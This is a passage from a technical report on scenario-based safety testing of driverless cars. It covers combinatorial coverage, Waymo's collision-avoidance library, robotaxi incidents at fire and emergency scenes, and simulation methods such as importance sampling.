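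By the same count, 25 tests can handle at most six factors. Grömping (2026), in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*, describes the classical construction that reaches this limit, and notes that mathematicians know the exact minimum only in special cases. Ten factors with five values are not among them. Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, give these bounds:

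| What the tests cover | Number of combinations | Fewest tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 1,125 | between 29 and 36 |
| Every triple | 15,000 | between 145 and 185 |
| Every set of four | 131,250 | between 725 and 1,245 |
| All ten factors together | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

Evidence from past software failures supports testing only small combinations of factors. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, reports that studies between 1999 and 2004 showed that one or two factors caused most software failures and that nearly all failures involved at most six. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites evidence that combinations of two to four inputs reveal more than 90% of failures. These figures come from conventional software, where a programmer's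 mistake often causes a failure only when a few "if" conditions are met. A neural network that processes a street scene has no such conditions, so it is less clear that the rule applies to it.

*ComOpT* (2021) gives some direct evidence from driving software. This open-source tool builds abstract scenarios that cover combinations of categories from a fixed list, then looks for places on a map where each could happen, such as T-junctions with pedestrian crossings. Its developers ran it on Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's driving software. In some situations Apollo hit crossing pedestrians, and in others it could not make a simple right turn. These failures are serious but easy to notice, and the software they tested is now five years old.

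Pairwise testing can miss the danger at the level crossing. A pairwise array will include every pair of the van, the crossing and the queue, but it may never put all three in one test. Its 36 tests contain at most 4,320 of the 15,000 possible triples, or 29%. The danger probably also depends on a fourth factor, a gap in oncoming traffic that lets the car pull out. A four-way array would include all four factors together. It takes 1,245 tests, which is not many for a simulator, so a developer who stops at pairs saves little simulator time.

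Stronger arrays leave other gaps. Testing at 30, 40 and 50 km/h does not establish how the car behaves at 46. The 2018 work on adversarial tests therefore uses covering arrays for the discrete choices and a search algorithm for continuous quantities such as speed. Arrays also don't cover the order of events unless that order is a factor. For example, to test a queue that forms only after the car has begun to pull out, the array needs a factor for when the queue forms.

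### How Waymo built and used a library

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues at Waymo (2022), is the most detailed public account of a robotaxi company's scenario library. Its test method covers conflicts in which another road user does something surprising and the car has to brake or swerve urgently. It leaves out broken sensors and other faults, which Waymo examines separately.

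Analysts start with a language for describing conflicts. Its terms cover the type of road user, where each one starts and ends, the signs and signals, features of the road, and the manoeuvre. Analysts combine these terms systematically and remove combinations that do not apply. If the operational design domain (ODD) excludes unprotected left turns, they remove scenarios with those turns. They also remove pairs of movements that cannot conflict, such as two vehicles approaching from opposite directions and both turning right.

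The analysts then compare the list with records of human crashes, including the US road safety agency's national databases, to confirm that it covers every known type of crash. Police reports contain little about the seconds before a crash, and some kinds are underreported, so Waymo also uses dashcam footage and a large study that filmed ordinary people driving. These recordings provide realistic speeds and accelerations for the logical scenarios.

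The analysts add "salient factors" to these basic conflicts. These are properties of the scene or the people in it that could change how well the car performs, such as a steep hill, a low sun or a parked truck that blocks the view. When Waymo enters a new city, it uses these factors to decide which old scenarios still apply and which new ones it needs. For San Francisco and central Phoenix, it started from the library for Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, then removed roundabouts and tunnels and added light rail.

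Some differences between the cities showed up only in the driving data. In San Francisco, Waymo's test cars met eight to nine times as many pedestrians as in Chandler. Moments with more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times as likely, and people on scooters and skateboards passed close and fast 17 times as often. In response, the team added scenarios in which a pedestrian breaks out of a crowd into the car's path, a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crosswalk, or someone jumps from the back of a double-parked truck. This procedure is good at spotting what a new city has more of, but it depends on analysts deciding what to count. Here they had picked categories that could lead to a collision.

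#### The attentive driver as a yardstick

For each scenario, Waymo compares its car with a computer model of a human driver who is sober and watching the conflict. The model's response time is based on recordings of real people, who react faster when a surprise unfolds quickly. Kusano and colleagues simulate the model braking, swerving left and swerving right, then count only the best result, an advantage no human has. In simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes, replacing the driver who had to respond with the model prevented 84% of the serious injury risk.

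The team sorts the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict, such as vehicles cutting across from the side. It also forms two large groups, one for conflicts with vehicles and one for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. In every group, the car must have no more collisions, and no more events with a serious injury risk, than the model driver. Waymo uses a model driver that reacts faster for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles, and counts an impact with a child as serious at a lower estimated risk.

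The criterion does not give a crash rate, because the library does not weight scenarios by how often they occur. Waymo also selects scenarios that can separate good drivers from slightly worse ones. It varies the model's response time and adds scenarios to any group in which the change makes no statistically significant difference. Scenarios that the model always or never passes get less attention. That is sensible for comparing reactions, but an ADS may fail to understand a hazard that any human would handle easily. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge this and leave such failures to Waymo's other methods.

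#### Checking the simulator on a track

Waymo runs the whole evaluation in simulation, mostly with sensor data that its staff recorded on a closed track. Drivers and performers first rehearse each scene with only one participant moving at a time. Engineers can later change positions and speeds in the simulation to turn a safely staged scene into a near-crash. When staging a scene is too dangerous or impractical, as with light rail, they generate the sensor data artificially.

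Before each launch, staff reproduce about 70 scenarios on the track with the same software and soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track does, and if the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one in most runs. It should therefore err on the pessimistic side. The check only works with targets that a car can hit without harm, so it provides no comparable evidence for conflicts with other vehicles, which make up 52% of the library.

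#### What the evaluation found

The library for San Francisco and Phoenix held more than 13,000 scenarios, and Waymo's software met the criterion for both collisions and serious injuries. The team then reran the scenarios in simulated light fog, which is within the ODD. When the team repeated the evaluation about ten times with the same software, a group's collision score seldom changed by more than 1.5% of the group's scenarios.

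Such scores can be hard to interpret. In one group of scenarios with crossing pedestrians, the new software had more simulated collisions than the previous version. The older version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and made no change, since it still met the criterion.

Waymo found gaps in its library when it reviewed 419 events from road testing in which a test driver had taken control and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have collided while responding to another road user. The library did not cover 106 of them (25%), so the team added scenarios for these. In 46 of the 106, a vehicle left a parking space or a driveway in a novel way. The library already covered most such conflicts, as Kusano and colleagues conclude, but a quarter is a large share for a company with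 more than ten years of road testing, especially since cars commonly pull out of driveways.

The method was not built for subtle cases and helps little with them. A fire hose, for example, does not make a surprising move, and if the car drives over it, there is no collision to count. The car also scores well if it stops in front of the hydrant, because the collision count excludes impacts while the car is stationary, and the method does not estimate the risk that the car's final position poses to others. Kusano and colleagues leave the search for unknown hazards to hazard analysis, checks of the vehicle's hardware and software, and "simulated deployments", in which new software drives through large amounts of recorded traffic.

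Waymo was already extending the method to trucks in 2022 and using a growing share of artificial sensor data. Its library must have changed a good deal since. The roads in the San Francisco evaluation had speed limits of up to 30 mph, whereas Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification*, write that Waymo's permit conditions allow 65 mph. They also observe that the leading companies keep much of their methodology secret to protect their competitive advantage. Outsiders therefore have to judge Waymo's present library largely by a four-year-old description.

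### Shared libraries and rare events

A company that builds its library alone starts without scenarios for the hazards its competitors have already met, so several groups have tried to pool scenarios. Safety Pool, a database run by Deepen AI and the University of Warwick, lets organisations exchange scenarios and compare results. In Germany, two successors to PEGASUS, VVM and SET Level, developed methods and simulation tools with a focus on city traffic. ISO 34502, the international standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, uses the three levels of scenario. Its companion standards cover terms (ISO 34501), the description of ODDs (ISO 34503) and the categories of scenario (ISO 34504).

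Common formats let people share scenarios but do not determine which ones they share. *The ConScenD Dataset* consists of concrete scenarios extracted from recordings of motorway traffic according to the UN regulation on automated lane keeping. The scenarios are in standard file formats, so any developer with a compatible simulator can run them. Because they come from events that happened during recording, they are useful for testing how a car handles cut-ins but not unusual hazards such as fire hoses.

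Collections of rare events are closer to what a robotaxi developer needs. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* that a Waymo team picked out 11 kinds of rare scenario from 6.4 million miles of driving logs, including flocks of birds crossing the road and motorcycles out of control. Together, the 11 kinds made up 0.03% of the data. At that rate, 100 hours of driving would include less than two minutes of these scenarios.

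Software can review most of the footage. Xiong and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the risk in a traffic clip from the movements of the road users. The training scores combined a model of the risk a driver would perceive with the physical consequences of a collision. On one dataset, the network's AUC was 0.792, meaning that it ranked a hazardous clip above a harmless one about 79% of the time. That is accurate enough to choose which clips a person should review first. But because the score is based on movement and impact energy, it will be low for a hazard such as a car rolling slowly over a hose.

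Language models can write scenarios without any recording, and the functional level suits them because it uses ordinary language. However, they may produce many similar scenarios. The models that Wu and colleagues tested on hazard analysis were also weak on situational details such as slopes and distances. A logical scenario needs those details, so an engineer would have to supply them or take them from data. A simulator can then be used to discard scenarios in which the software breaks no safety limit, as in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, but this filter works only for dangers that someone has expressed as a limit.

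### What coverage measures

Developers want to know when a library is complete enough. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes two families of measures. Scenario coverage looks at features of the scenarios themselves, for instance how many types of junction or manoeuvre the tests include. Combinatorial coverage is the share of all possible combinations of a given size that occur in at least one test:

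coverage = combinations tested / combinations possible

A pairwise array of 36 tests for the ten factors covers 100% of pairs but at most 29% of triples. A claim of "full coverage" therefore means little unless the developer also says how many factors each combination includes. Menzel and colleagues make a related complaint that systematic ways of picking test values do not establish what level of coverage would be meaningful.

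A more serious limit is that coverage is measured only against the factors the developer has listed. Suppose the ten factors describe streets, traffic and weather but not fire hoses, and the tests cover all 1,125 pairs. After a firefighter visits, the developer adds an eleventh factor, "hose across the lane", with the values yes and no. This adds 100 possible pairs. None of the old tests included a hose, so they cover only 50 of the new pairs, and coverage drops from 100% to 96%. The car and the tests haven't changed, and the gap existed before the visit, but the measure couldn't show it until someone named the factor. The four-point drop also looks minor, because the measure gives a hose at night the same weight as a slightly wider lane.

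A better check compares the library with a list compiled by someone else or drawn from events on the road. For example, a comparison with Waymo's 419 events revealed a gap of 25% in a library built from systematic analysis and crash records. But the review included only events for which a simulation ended in a collision. If a test driver had braked for a fire hose, the simulation would have shown the car driving over it without hitting anyone, and the event would have been left out.

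## Consulting firefighters and others who know the road

Developers can only add a hazard to a scenario library if somebody has thought of it, and an engineer who has never worked at a fire may not think of a hose lying across the road. Developers therefore consult firefighters, police officers, paramedics and road crews, who deal with such hazards every day. They later see how the cars behave at real emergencies, so their complaints are a good way to judge what the consultation achieved.

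### What the experts know

Firefighters know where a hose is likely to be as well as what it is for. One night in June 2022, a San Francisco crew had laid large charged hoses across a street to supply another engine further down a side road. A driverless car stopped completely at the hoses, then drove over them at 10 to 15 mph. The crew's account is in one of the fire department's *Unusual Occurrence* reports, which officers send to their chief. An engineer who pictures a hose beside a burning building might not think to test the car at a junction down the road.

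Scenes also change while a car is in them. A fire battalion chief told city council members in Austin, Texas, that a Waymo car had entered a fire scene there in October 2025, backed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with pressurised water, The Austin Chronicle reported. An empty hose lies flat and looks harmless, but a firefighter knows that it will fill with water. The earlier requirement that a car stop with its front wheels three metres short of a hose would therefore need a counterpart for the rear wheels when a car is reversing.

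People at the scene of an emergency signal to drivers with whatever they have. In March 2023, a San Francisco crew clearing a fallen tree shone a hand lamp at an approaching driverless Waymo to slow it down. The car stopped at the last moment, a few feet from the fire engine. That month, the officer of a fire truck rang its bell and gave a short blast on the horn to ask two stationary cars from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, to move. At least one moved a few inches. Most drivers would understand a lamp or a bell used this way, but an engineer working from the traffic code might not think to design for either.

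Some experts can describe hazards that they have not yet seen. In April 2022, a Cruise car stopped beside a parked rubbish truck, and the two vehicles blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire. A fire officer who reviewed the incident described another case the officer had "long envisioned", in which two self-driving cars would wait side by side at a red light and neither would cross it to let a fire engine through. This hazard is easy to miss because each car obeys the light and a camera would detect nothing odd.

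Experts also know how their own organisations work. Cruise's guide encouraged responders to ring a toll-free number, but deputy chief Darius Luttropp explained in Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* that the San Francisco Fire Department does not issue mobile phones to its crews. In Austin, the dispatch system automatically emails robotaxi companies about critical fires. Police lieutenant William White said in *The Future of Autonomous Vehicles and Policing* (2025), published by the American police research group PERF, that this was impractical for police calls because they change too fast. San Francisco's police use a rule of thumb instead. When dispatchers reroute buses around an incident, they also ask the companies to keep their cars out of the area.

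### Drawing the knowledge out

Interviewers usually learn more by asking about one past incident than by asking a broad question such as "What should our cars look out for?", which tends to get a broad answer. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed one such technique, the critical decision method, partly through work with fire commanders. The commander recounts a single fire and the interviewer draws up a timeline. The interviewer then goes back through each decision with the commander and asks what they noticed, what they expected to happen next and what a beginner would have got wrong. A developer can also ask what would have happened if an empty car had been standing there.

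Walk-throughs reveal details that people no longer think to mention. A crew might park an engine at a real junction and show where the hose would go if the nearest hydrant were out of order. Engineers could then measure how far from the fire a car would have to stop, and check whether its cameras could see the hose from there.

In a staged scene, the crew can see how the car responds when they charge an empty hose, move a cone, or wave the car on and then change their minds. Something similar happened by accident in San Francisco in April 2023, when firefighters were practising with hoses behind a row of traffic cones outside their station. A Cruise car stopped at the cones, then drove into the work area and through the jet of water.

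Group sessions need more structure, because junior staff may defer to a chief. In a structured elicitation, each expert first lists hazards alone. A facilitator then combines the lists and removes the names. In a second round, the experts add hazards and rate each one. Mixing professions also helps. A dispatcher, for example, knows how long an autonomous vehicle company takes to answer its hotline, which a firefighter at the scene may never find out.

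### What experts leave out

Experts are poor at noticing what is missing from a list. In an experiment published in 1978, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start, with several main branches removed in some versions. People who saw those versions should have assigned far more probability to "all other problems", but they assigned only a little more. Experienced mechanics also underestimated how much was missing. If a developer shows firefighters a draft list and asks whether it is complete, they will probably agree too readily, so they should write their own list before seeing the draft.

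People also recall dramatic or recent events more easily than dull ones, so they may mention a fallen power line before they mention a car that waits too long at a green light. Similarly, the hospital teams described earlier did not list omitted doses, the most common failure in their own incident database.

Accounts of the same event can differ too. In reports on the April 2023 hose drill, one officer wrote that the car had driven through the stream of water, while another wrote only that it had passed a hose in use. In August 2023, a fire department memo stated that two stalled Cruise cars had blocked two lanes near a fatally injured pedestrian. But video that Cruise showed to the publication Understanding AI had both cars in the same lane, with other traffic getting past.

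Companies' accounts need checking as well. White told PERF that Waymo responded to one complaint by saying it had checked its video and the car had operated within its parameters. He then found footage from an officer's body camera and concluded the car had broken the law. Interviewers can correct some errors on each side by playing both recordings to the people who were there.

Crews keep less complete written records when they are busiest. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, transit controllers reported more blocked buses and trams by voice than anyone wrote down, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed for several city agencies. Responders also have little reason to record a car that caused no problems. Their reports therefore help identify kinds of hazard but are a poor basis for estimating how often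 each occurs.

### What developers have done

Waymo's earliest well-documented work with responders was on detecting their vehicles. Waymo's *Recognizing the sights and sounds of emergency vehicles* describes a 2017 test day with the police and fire departments of Chandler, Arizona. Police cars, motorcycles, ambulances, fire engines and a few undercover vehicles followed, passed and led Waymo's minivans by day and night. The minivans recorded them at various speeds, distances and angles to build a library for training the software. Waymo's new sensors could detect sirens twice as far away as the old ones, and the company was training the software to work out the direction of the sound, so that a car might pull over for a siren behind it but yield at a junction for one ahead.

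These recordings would help a car make way for a moving fire engine, but not deal with the hoses and crew around the engine once it has parked. In effect, the fire department supplied vehicles for the sensors to record, which made little use of what its staff know.

Later work drew more on what firefighters and other responders know. Waymo published a guide for responders in 2018 after what it called extensive dialogue with public safety officials. It also did user research with emergency officials in San Francisco and Phoenix and ran closed-course tests. Waymo credits this work with capabilities that include better siren detection, real-time response to hand signals and a secure way for responders to switch a car to manual driving. It has not published the interview questions or a list of the hazards the officials named, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone mentioned hoses.

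In 2024, the German testing company TÜV SÜD reviewed Waymo's programme for responders and found that it met an industry guideline on emergency protocols. TÜV SÜD also took part in closed-course tests and, by Waymo's account, confirmed that the cars could recognise officers' instructions and handle an active accident scene. Waymo's announcement gives neither the number of trials nor a pass rate. The review is good evidence that Waymo had procedures and that its cars could do these things under test conditions, but much weaker evidence of how reliably they do them at a crowded scene at night.

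#### Training responders is a different activity

Much of what companies publish about working with responders concerns training them to deal with the cars. *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023), a set of slides from a California hearing in August 2023, gives Waymo's count of 2,500 responders trained in more than 100 sessions. The sessions covered topics including how a car reacts to sirens, how to free passengers and how to disconnect the power. By the time of the TÜV SÜD review, the total had passed 15,000. In December 2025, Waymo and GHSA, an association of state road safety offices, added a free online course also open to tow-truck operators (GHSA, 2025).

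Training is useful because it lets an officer move a stranded car, but engineers learn from it only if someone passes the responders' questions back to them. Waymo says that this happens and cites a QR code on its cars that helps responders reach the company quickly. In 2023, two retired highway patrol captains, a retired police chief and a retired FBI supervisor ran the outreach. Their combined 125 years of experience was all in law enforcement. Nicole Jones, a deputy chief in the San Francisco police, told PERF that her contacts at the companies were former officers, and said, "I'm not talking to the engineer."

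Less is public about other developers. Cruise held training sessions, made videos and updated its plan for dealing with law enforcement at least once a year. White found Cruise more open with Austin's police than Waymo, which had not shown them any video. Aurora and Zoox publish material for responders, but it appears under training resources and contains little about what the companies have learned from responders. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute worked with the university's emergency-training service on guides for responders. It also identified gaps in knowledge and policy, and developers could use those findings.

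### San Francisco in 2022 and 2023

The best-known hose incident took place on 9 February 2023. *'You Stay!'* (Cole, 2023) describes police footage of a Waymo car inching towards hoses that firefighters had filled with water at a fire near the city's Sunset District. An officer lit a flare, shouted at the car to stay and asked his dispatcher to find someone who could disable it. Remote staff disabled the car, and someone eventually got in and drove it away. Waymo said it was working on teaching its cars to follow such instructions. The car stayed off the hoses, but at least one officer had to give it his full attention during a fire.

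The fire department's reports from January to April 2023 contain many details that a developer would want from an interview. The right-hand column below gives the lesson in each.

| Date in 2023 | What happened | What a firefighter would know |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January | A Cruise car stopped on a hose, between an engine and its crew. It took five more minutes to move after an officer had reached the operator. | The gap between an engine and its crew is a workplace, however empty it looks. |
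| 21 March | Two Cruise cars drove through caution tape, caught a low-hanging overhead wire on their roofs and went on through a second line of tape. | Tape closes the whole block, and a fallen wire may be live. This one was not. |
| 16 April | A Cruise car blocked an engine that had gone round the block to supply water from the other side. The call was a false alarm. | Engines approach from several directions, so the street behind the fire also has to stay clear. |
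| 20 April | A Cruise car crept towards a fire, close to firefighters and a supply hose, until a firefighter put chocks against a front tyre. | Creeping forward is not cautious when people are working around the car. |

By the August hearing, the department had logged about 50 written reports of interference that year. Its chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said five incidents had occurred in the previous week (Kerr, 2023). City officials complained that the companies' training "does not address current problems". They wanted cars that recognised caution tape, cones and wires and that obeyed people directing traffic, since an officer cannot leave a junction to talk to a remote adviser about one car. They also asked the companies to pay the city's costs, work on improvements with responders and have responders evaluate them. They said recent discussions with both companies had shown the potential of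 working more closely.

Luttropp described three specific requests to Understanding AI: a way to take manual control of a stalled car, a way to talk to remote staff without leaning through a window, and a way to notify companies automatically of places to avoid. Waymo replied that its cars already allowed manual control. It was testing sound alerts that people outside the car could hear and extending a notification system from Phoenix to San Francisco. Cruise also offered a way to take over the car, but its representative mentioned no plans for a notification system.

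Understanding AI counted at least 68 incidents in the department's records. More than 60 were from 2023, when the two companies had driven over 4 million miles in the city. That is fewer than one incident per 60,000 miles, but most of those miles were on streets with no emergency. No reliable rate per emergency encountered appears to be public. If a car came across an emergency once every 1,000 miles, one incident per 60,000 miles would mean trouble in one encounter out of 60. At one emergency every 10,000 miles, it would mean trouble in one out of six.

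There is no good comparison with human drivers either. Two emergency doctors told Understanding AI that drivers commonly get in the way of ambulances. The police officials who spoke to PERF in 2025 had not found that autonomous vehicles endangered the public more than human drivers did. They were judging overall safety, and they still complained about how the cars responded to officers directing traffic.

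### The complaints of 2025 and 2026

The power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 stopped many Waymo cars at once. Waymo later disclosed that the 829 cars it had operating in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. Most resumed driving on their own, but staff or responders had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

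Three of the stopped cars directly hindered the fire department, according to the city agencies' filing. One was in the way at the burning substation that had caused the power cut, and firefighters had to move it before more units could arrive. Another blocked a unit on its way to an active fire, although the city had twice told the companies to avoid the area. A third delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

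Early on 1 March 2026, a gunman opened fire in Austin's nightlife district. A Waymo car stopped across a street and blocked an ambulance, which took another route. The Texas Tribune's *Questions about self-driving cars amplify after one blocked an ambulance* (2026) reported that a police officer drove the car into a garage within two minutes of reaching it. Waymo told CBS News that the car had begun a U-turn to clear the way. Emergency officials said the delay had no significant effect on patients. The officer's quick removal of the car supports the case for training.

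Training helped less a few blocks away, where firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances. Four or five Waymo cars were standing at a junction with ambulances queuing behind them. Firefighters and police tried to wave the cars on for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light, but the cars moved only after responders had contacted Waymo's remote staff. The city had also expected Waymo to keep its cars about 1,000 feet (300 metres) from the scene, but the exclusion zone was much smaller and came late. White told the council that officers had noticed since July 2023 that the cars had trouble with people directing traffic.

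Waymo sent nobody to the council meeting in April. It said it had already answered the city's questions and given a confidential account of lessons learned and planned improvements. At the time, the city's dashboard listed 248 incidents of all kinds since 2023, none independently verified.

Remote staff may also be too few for such events. About 70 assistants were on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). That may be enough when calls for help are scattered, but it is unlikely to be enough when one event stops hundreds of cars.

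Waymo began operating in Dallas the week before the Austin shooting, while the city's emergency officials were still working out how to deal with driverless cars. DeLatte (2026), in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*, reported on body-camera video from a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building, where a deputy constable had to get into an empty Waymo car and drive it out of the emergency crews' way.

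On 8 July 2026, the US road safety regulator wrote to all developers of driverless cars about a clear pattern of cars driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called this a functional insufficiency, the term that ISO 21448 uses, and wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" Under that standard, they therefore belong among the known hazardous scenarios.

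Morrison asked for meetings by the end of the month to hear the companies' solutions. NHTSA had not opened a formal investigation when Axios covered the letter in *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses*, and Waymo declined to comment. The companies' proposals at the meetings do not appear to be public.

Responders were still raising the same problems at the end of the year. In October, Salvatore Cassano, a former New York fire commissioner, urged the state to keep driverless cars off its streets, citing interference at emergency scenes elsewhere (FireRescue1, *Former FDNY commissioner urges N.Y. to block driverless cars over safety fears*, 2026). On 2 December, Z100 Portland's *Firefighter Concerns Over Waymo* (2026) described a letter from Portland's firefighters' association to city officials. Waymo's cars were learning the city's streets ahead of a launch. The firefighters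 wanted the cars to be able to recognise emergency zones before they drove autonomously, and to yield to approaching emergency vehicles. They also asked for training in securing and disabling the cars.

A University of California, Berkeley survey may show how common such experiences are. FireRescue1's *Survey asks fire, EMS and police* (2026) said on 24 November that the results could help shape vehicle design, and the researchers were still looking for participants. The survey is anonymous, takes five to eight minutes and is open to responders who have never met an autonomous vehicle on a call, according to Cedar News' *What's it like to respond around autonomous vehicles?* (2026). Including them should reduce the bias towards people with a complaint, although volunteers may still have strong views. Such a short survey will probably show more about how often problems occur than about how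 a fire scene develops.

### Not asked, not understood or not heeded?

Waymo said it had worked on hand signals with officials, and TÜV SÜD watched its cars respond to instructions on a closed course. The failure in Austin therefore looks like insufficient performance, in the terms of ISO 21448, rather than a gap in the specification. Asking more firefighters what a raised hand means would not fix it, but they could help by staging harder tests, for instance with several officers gesturing at once, ambulances behind the car and a traffic light that contradicts the officers.

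The record on hoses is less clear. After the June 2022 incident, a fire officer asked a colleague to tell a named contact at Cruise how serious it was. Seven months later, a Cruise car stopped on a hose. The reports do not show whether the message reached Cruise or its engineers. Waymo certainly knew about hoses by August 2023, after the February incident and a hearing at which city officials cited the state law against driving over them. Two years later, its car in Austin backed over a hose. Waymo may have had no rule for hoses, or a rule that did not cover reversing, or its cameras may have missed a hose lying flat on the ground, but only its internal records could show which.

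The closest thing to an unheeded warning was the hotline's failure on 8 June 2025. San Francisco's dispatchers called it five times that day, for 38 minutes in all, without getting an effective response, and Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor. The long waits of December came six months later, so any staff Waymo added in between were not enough.

The San Francisco agencies observed that companies collaborate most when a permit decision is pending. They asked the state to make consultation on emergency plans mandatory and to have companies test the plans with public agencies in tabletop exercises, where participants talk through an imagined disaster. They also wanted data on where and for how long cars had stopped, which Waymo had given to the state in confidence. Without that data, the people who know the city's fire stations and ambulance routes cannot point out which stops mattered.

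### Other people who know the road

School transport staff had an experience like the firefighters'. In November 2025, Austin school district officials told Waymo that its cars were endangering pupils by passing stopped school buses. The district's assistant police chief told The Texas Tribune that Waymo at first rejected that assessment. Waymo issued a software update that month and collected data on the district's buses in December. The staff had offered their knowledge without being asked, but Waymo used it only after a meeting and a series of tickets.

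Some of what road crews know reaches developers as data. San Francisco publishes a feed of permitted street closures and emails major street changes to mapping and robotaxi companies. This works for planned roadworks, but a crew that closes a street around a fallen tree can warn an approaching car only with tape, cones and a lamp.

There is little public evidence that developers have consulted disabled pedestrians. The head of an organisation for blind people was listed to speak at the August 2023 hearing, but her panel's topic was how to clear a car that blocks emergency crews. A blind pedestrian could have told developers about other hazards, such as a quiet car that stops across a crossing and forces someone with a cane to walk round it through traffic.

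## Searching a simulator for failures

Developers use simulators to search for combinations of conditions in which their software fails, such as the speed, angle and light level at which a particular version will not stop for a charged fire hose. A firefighter can explain why a car must not cross the hose, but cannot know which combinations will cause the failure. In a simulator, the software can drive through many thousands of scenes without putting anyone at risk.

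A directed search runs as a loop. A generator proposes a scenario, such as the starting positions and speeds of everyone on a stretch of road. The driving software drives through it, and the run gets a score for how dangerous it was. The generator then uses the scores to choose the next scenario. If the car braked hard for a pedestrian who stepped out 20 metres ahead, the next pedestrian might step out at 18 metres. This works best with a graded score, such as the smallest gap between car and pedestrian. If the score records only "crash" or "no crash", every run before the first crash scores the same, so the generator can't use the scores to choose what to try next.

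Developers can also use a simulator without this loop, by replaying recorded traffic or drawing scenarios at random.

### Replaying recorded traffic

Waymo calls its large-scale replays "simulated deployments", and in 2020 it described two ways of running them. In one, a new software version drives through recordings of past trips. This is fast, and individual developers can do it. In the other, the new version drives a real car with a test driver on board, and engineers simulate only what would have happened after the driver took over. Waymo considers this second method more credible because the software was controlling the car most of the time. The 419 events that exposed gaps in its scenario library came from takeovers of this kind.

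Both variants need a model of how other people behave. A recording shows how a cyclist reacted to what the car did at the time. If the new software brakes earlier, the simulator has to predict how the cyclist would react instead, and Waymo acknowledges that these predictions are uncertain.

Developers with large archives also have to choose which recordings to examine. Many use time to collision and similar measures, but Xiong and colleagues point out that these cover only two road users at a time and rely on fixed thresholds, so they tend to miss hazards that involve several people.

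Waymo measures crashes, completed trips and compliance with the rules of the road. Compliance is the most promising measure for subtle cases, since a car that rolls over a fire hose breaks California law without hitting anyone. Trip completion could reward the wrong behavior, because a car that waits behind the hose does not finish its trip. Replaying recordings is a good way to check whether new software still handles situations the fleet has met, but neither measure helps if no recording contains a hose.

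### Why random sampling is slow

Random sampling can go beyond the recordings. Engineers build a statistical model of normal traffic, draw scenarios from it and count the failures. If the software fails with probability *p* in each run, the estimate after *n* runs has a relative error of about

√((1 − *p*) / (*np*))

Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million failure with an error of 10% takes about 100 million runs, enough to see roughly 100 failures. At one minute per run, this would take 190 years on one simulator or ten weeks on a thousand. The developer would have to start again with each new software version.

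The formula agrees well with an experiment from 2023. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues simulated a car on 400 metres of two-lane highway, where it crashed about once in six million runs. They needed 190 million random runs to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous scenarios more common in the simulator and then corrects for the exaggeration. The estimated failure rate is

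*p̂* = (1/*n*) Σ **1**[*f*(*xᵢ*) ≤ *γ*] × *P*(*xᵢ*) / *Q*(*xᵢ*)

where *xᵢ* is the scenario in run *i*, and *f* is a safety score that falls as the danger rises. The term **1**[*f*(*xᵢ*) ≤ *γ*] equals 1 if the score is at or below the danger threshold *γ*, and 0 otherwise. *P*(*xᵢ*) is the scenario's probability in normal traffic, and *Q*(*xᵢ*) is its probability under the altered distribution that the generator uses. Their ratio is a weight that reduces the contribution of scenarios the generator has made too common.

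Suppose one scene in a million leads to a crash in normal traffic, and the developer changes the generator so that such scenes make up one in a hundred. Each crash then has a weight of 0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001. About 100 of 10,000 runs end in a crash, so the estimated crash rate in normal traffic is 100 × 0.0001 / 10,000, or one in a million. The relative error is again about 10%, with 10,000 runs instead of 100 million.

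A good *Q* is hard to find. The ideal one would produce only failures, in proportion to how often each occurs in normal traffic, but the developer would already have to know the failure rate to write it down. The cross-entropy method approaches this ideal in rounds. The generator draws a few thousand scenarios, the software drives through them, and the method selects the most dangerous, say the top 1%. It then shifts the distribution towards those scenarios, using the weights to account for how likely each one is in normal traffic, and draws the next batch from the new distribution.

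*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to six vehicles on a simulated stretch of Interstate 80 in California. Under the learned distribution, the other vehicles boxed in the car under test, and those behind it drove 20% faster. Sampling from this distribution produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling.

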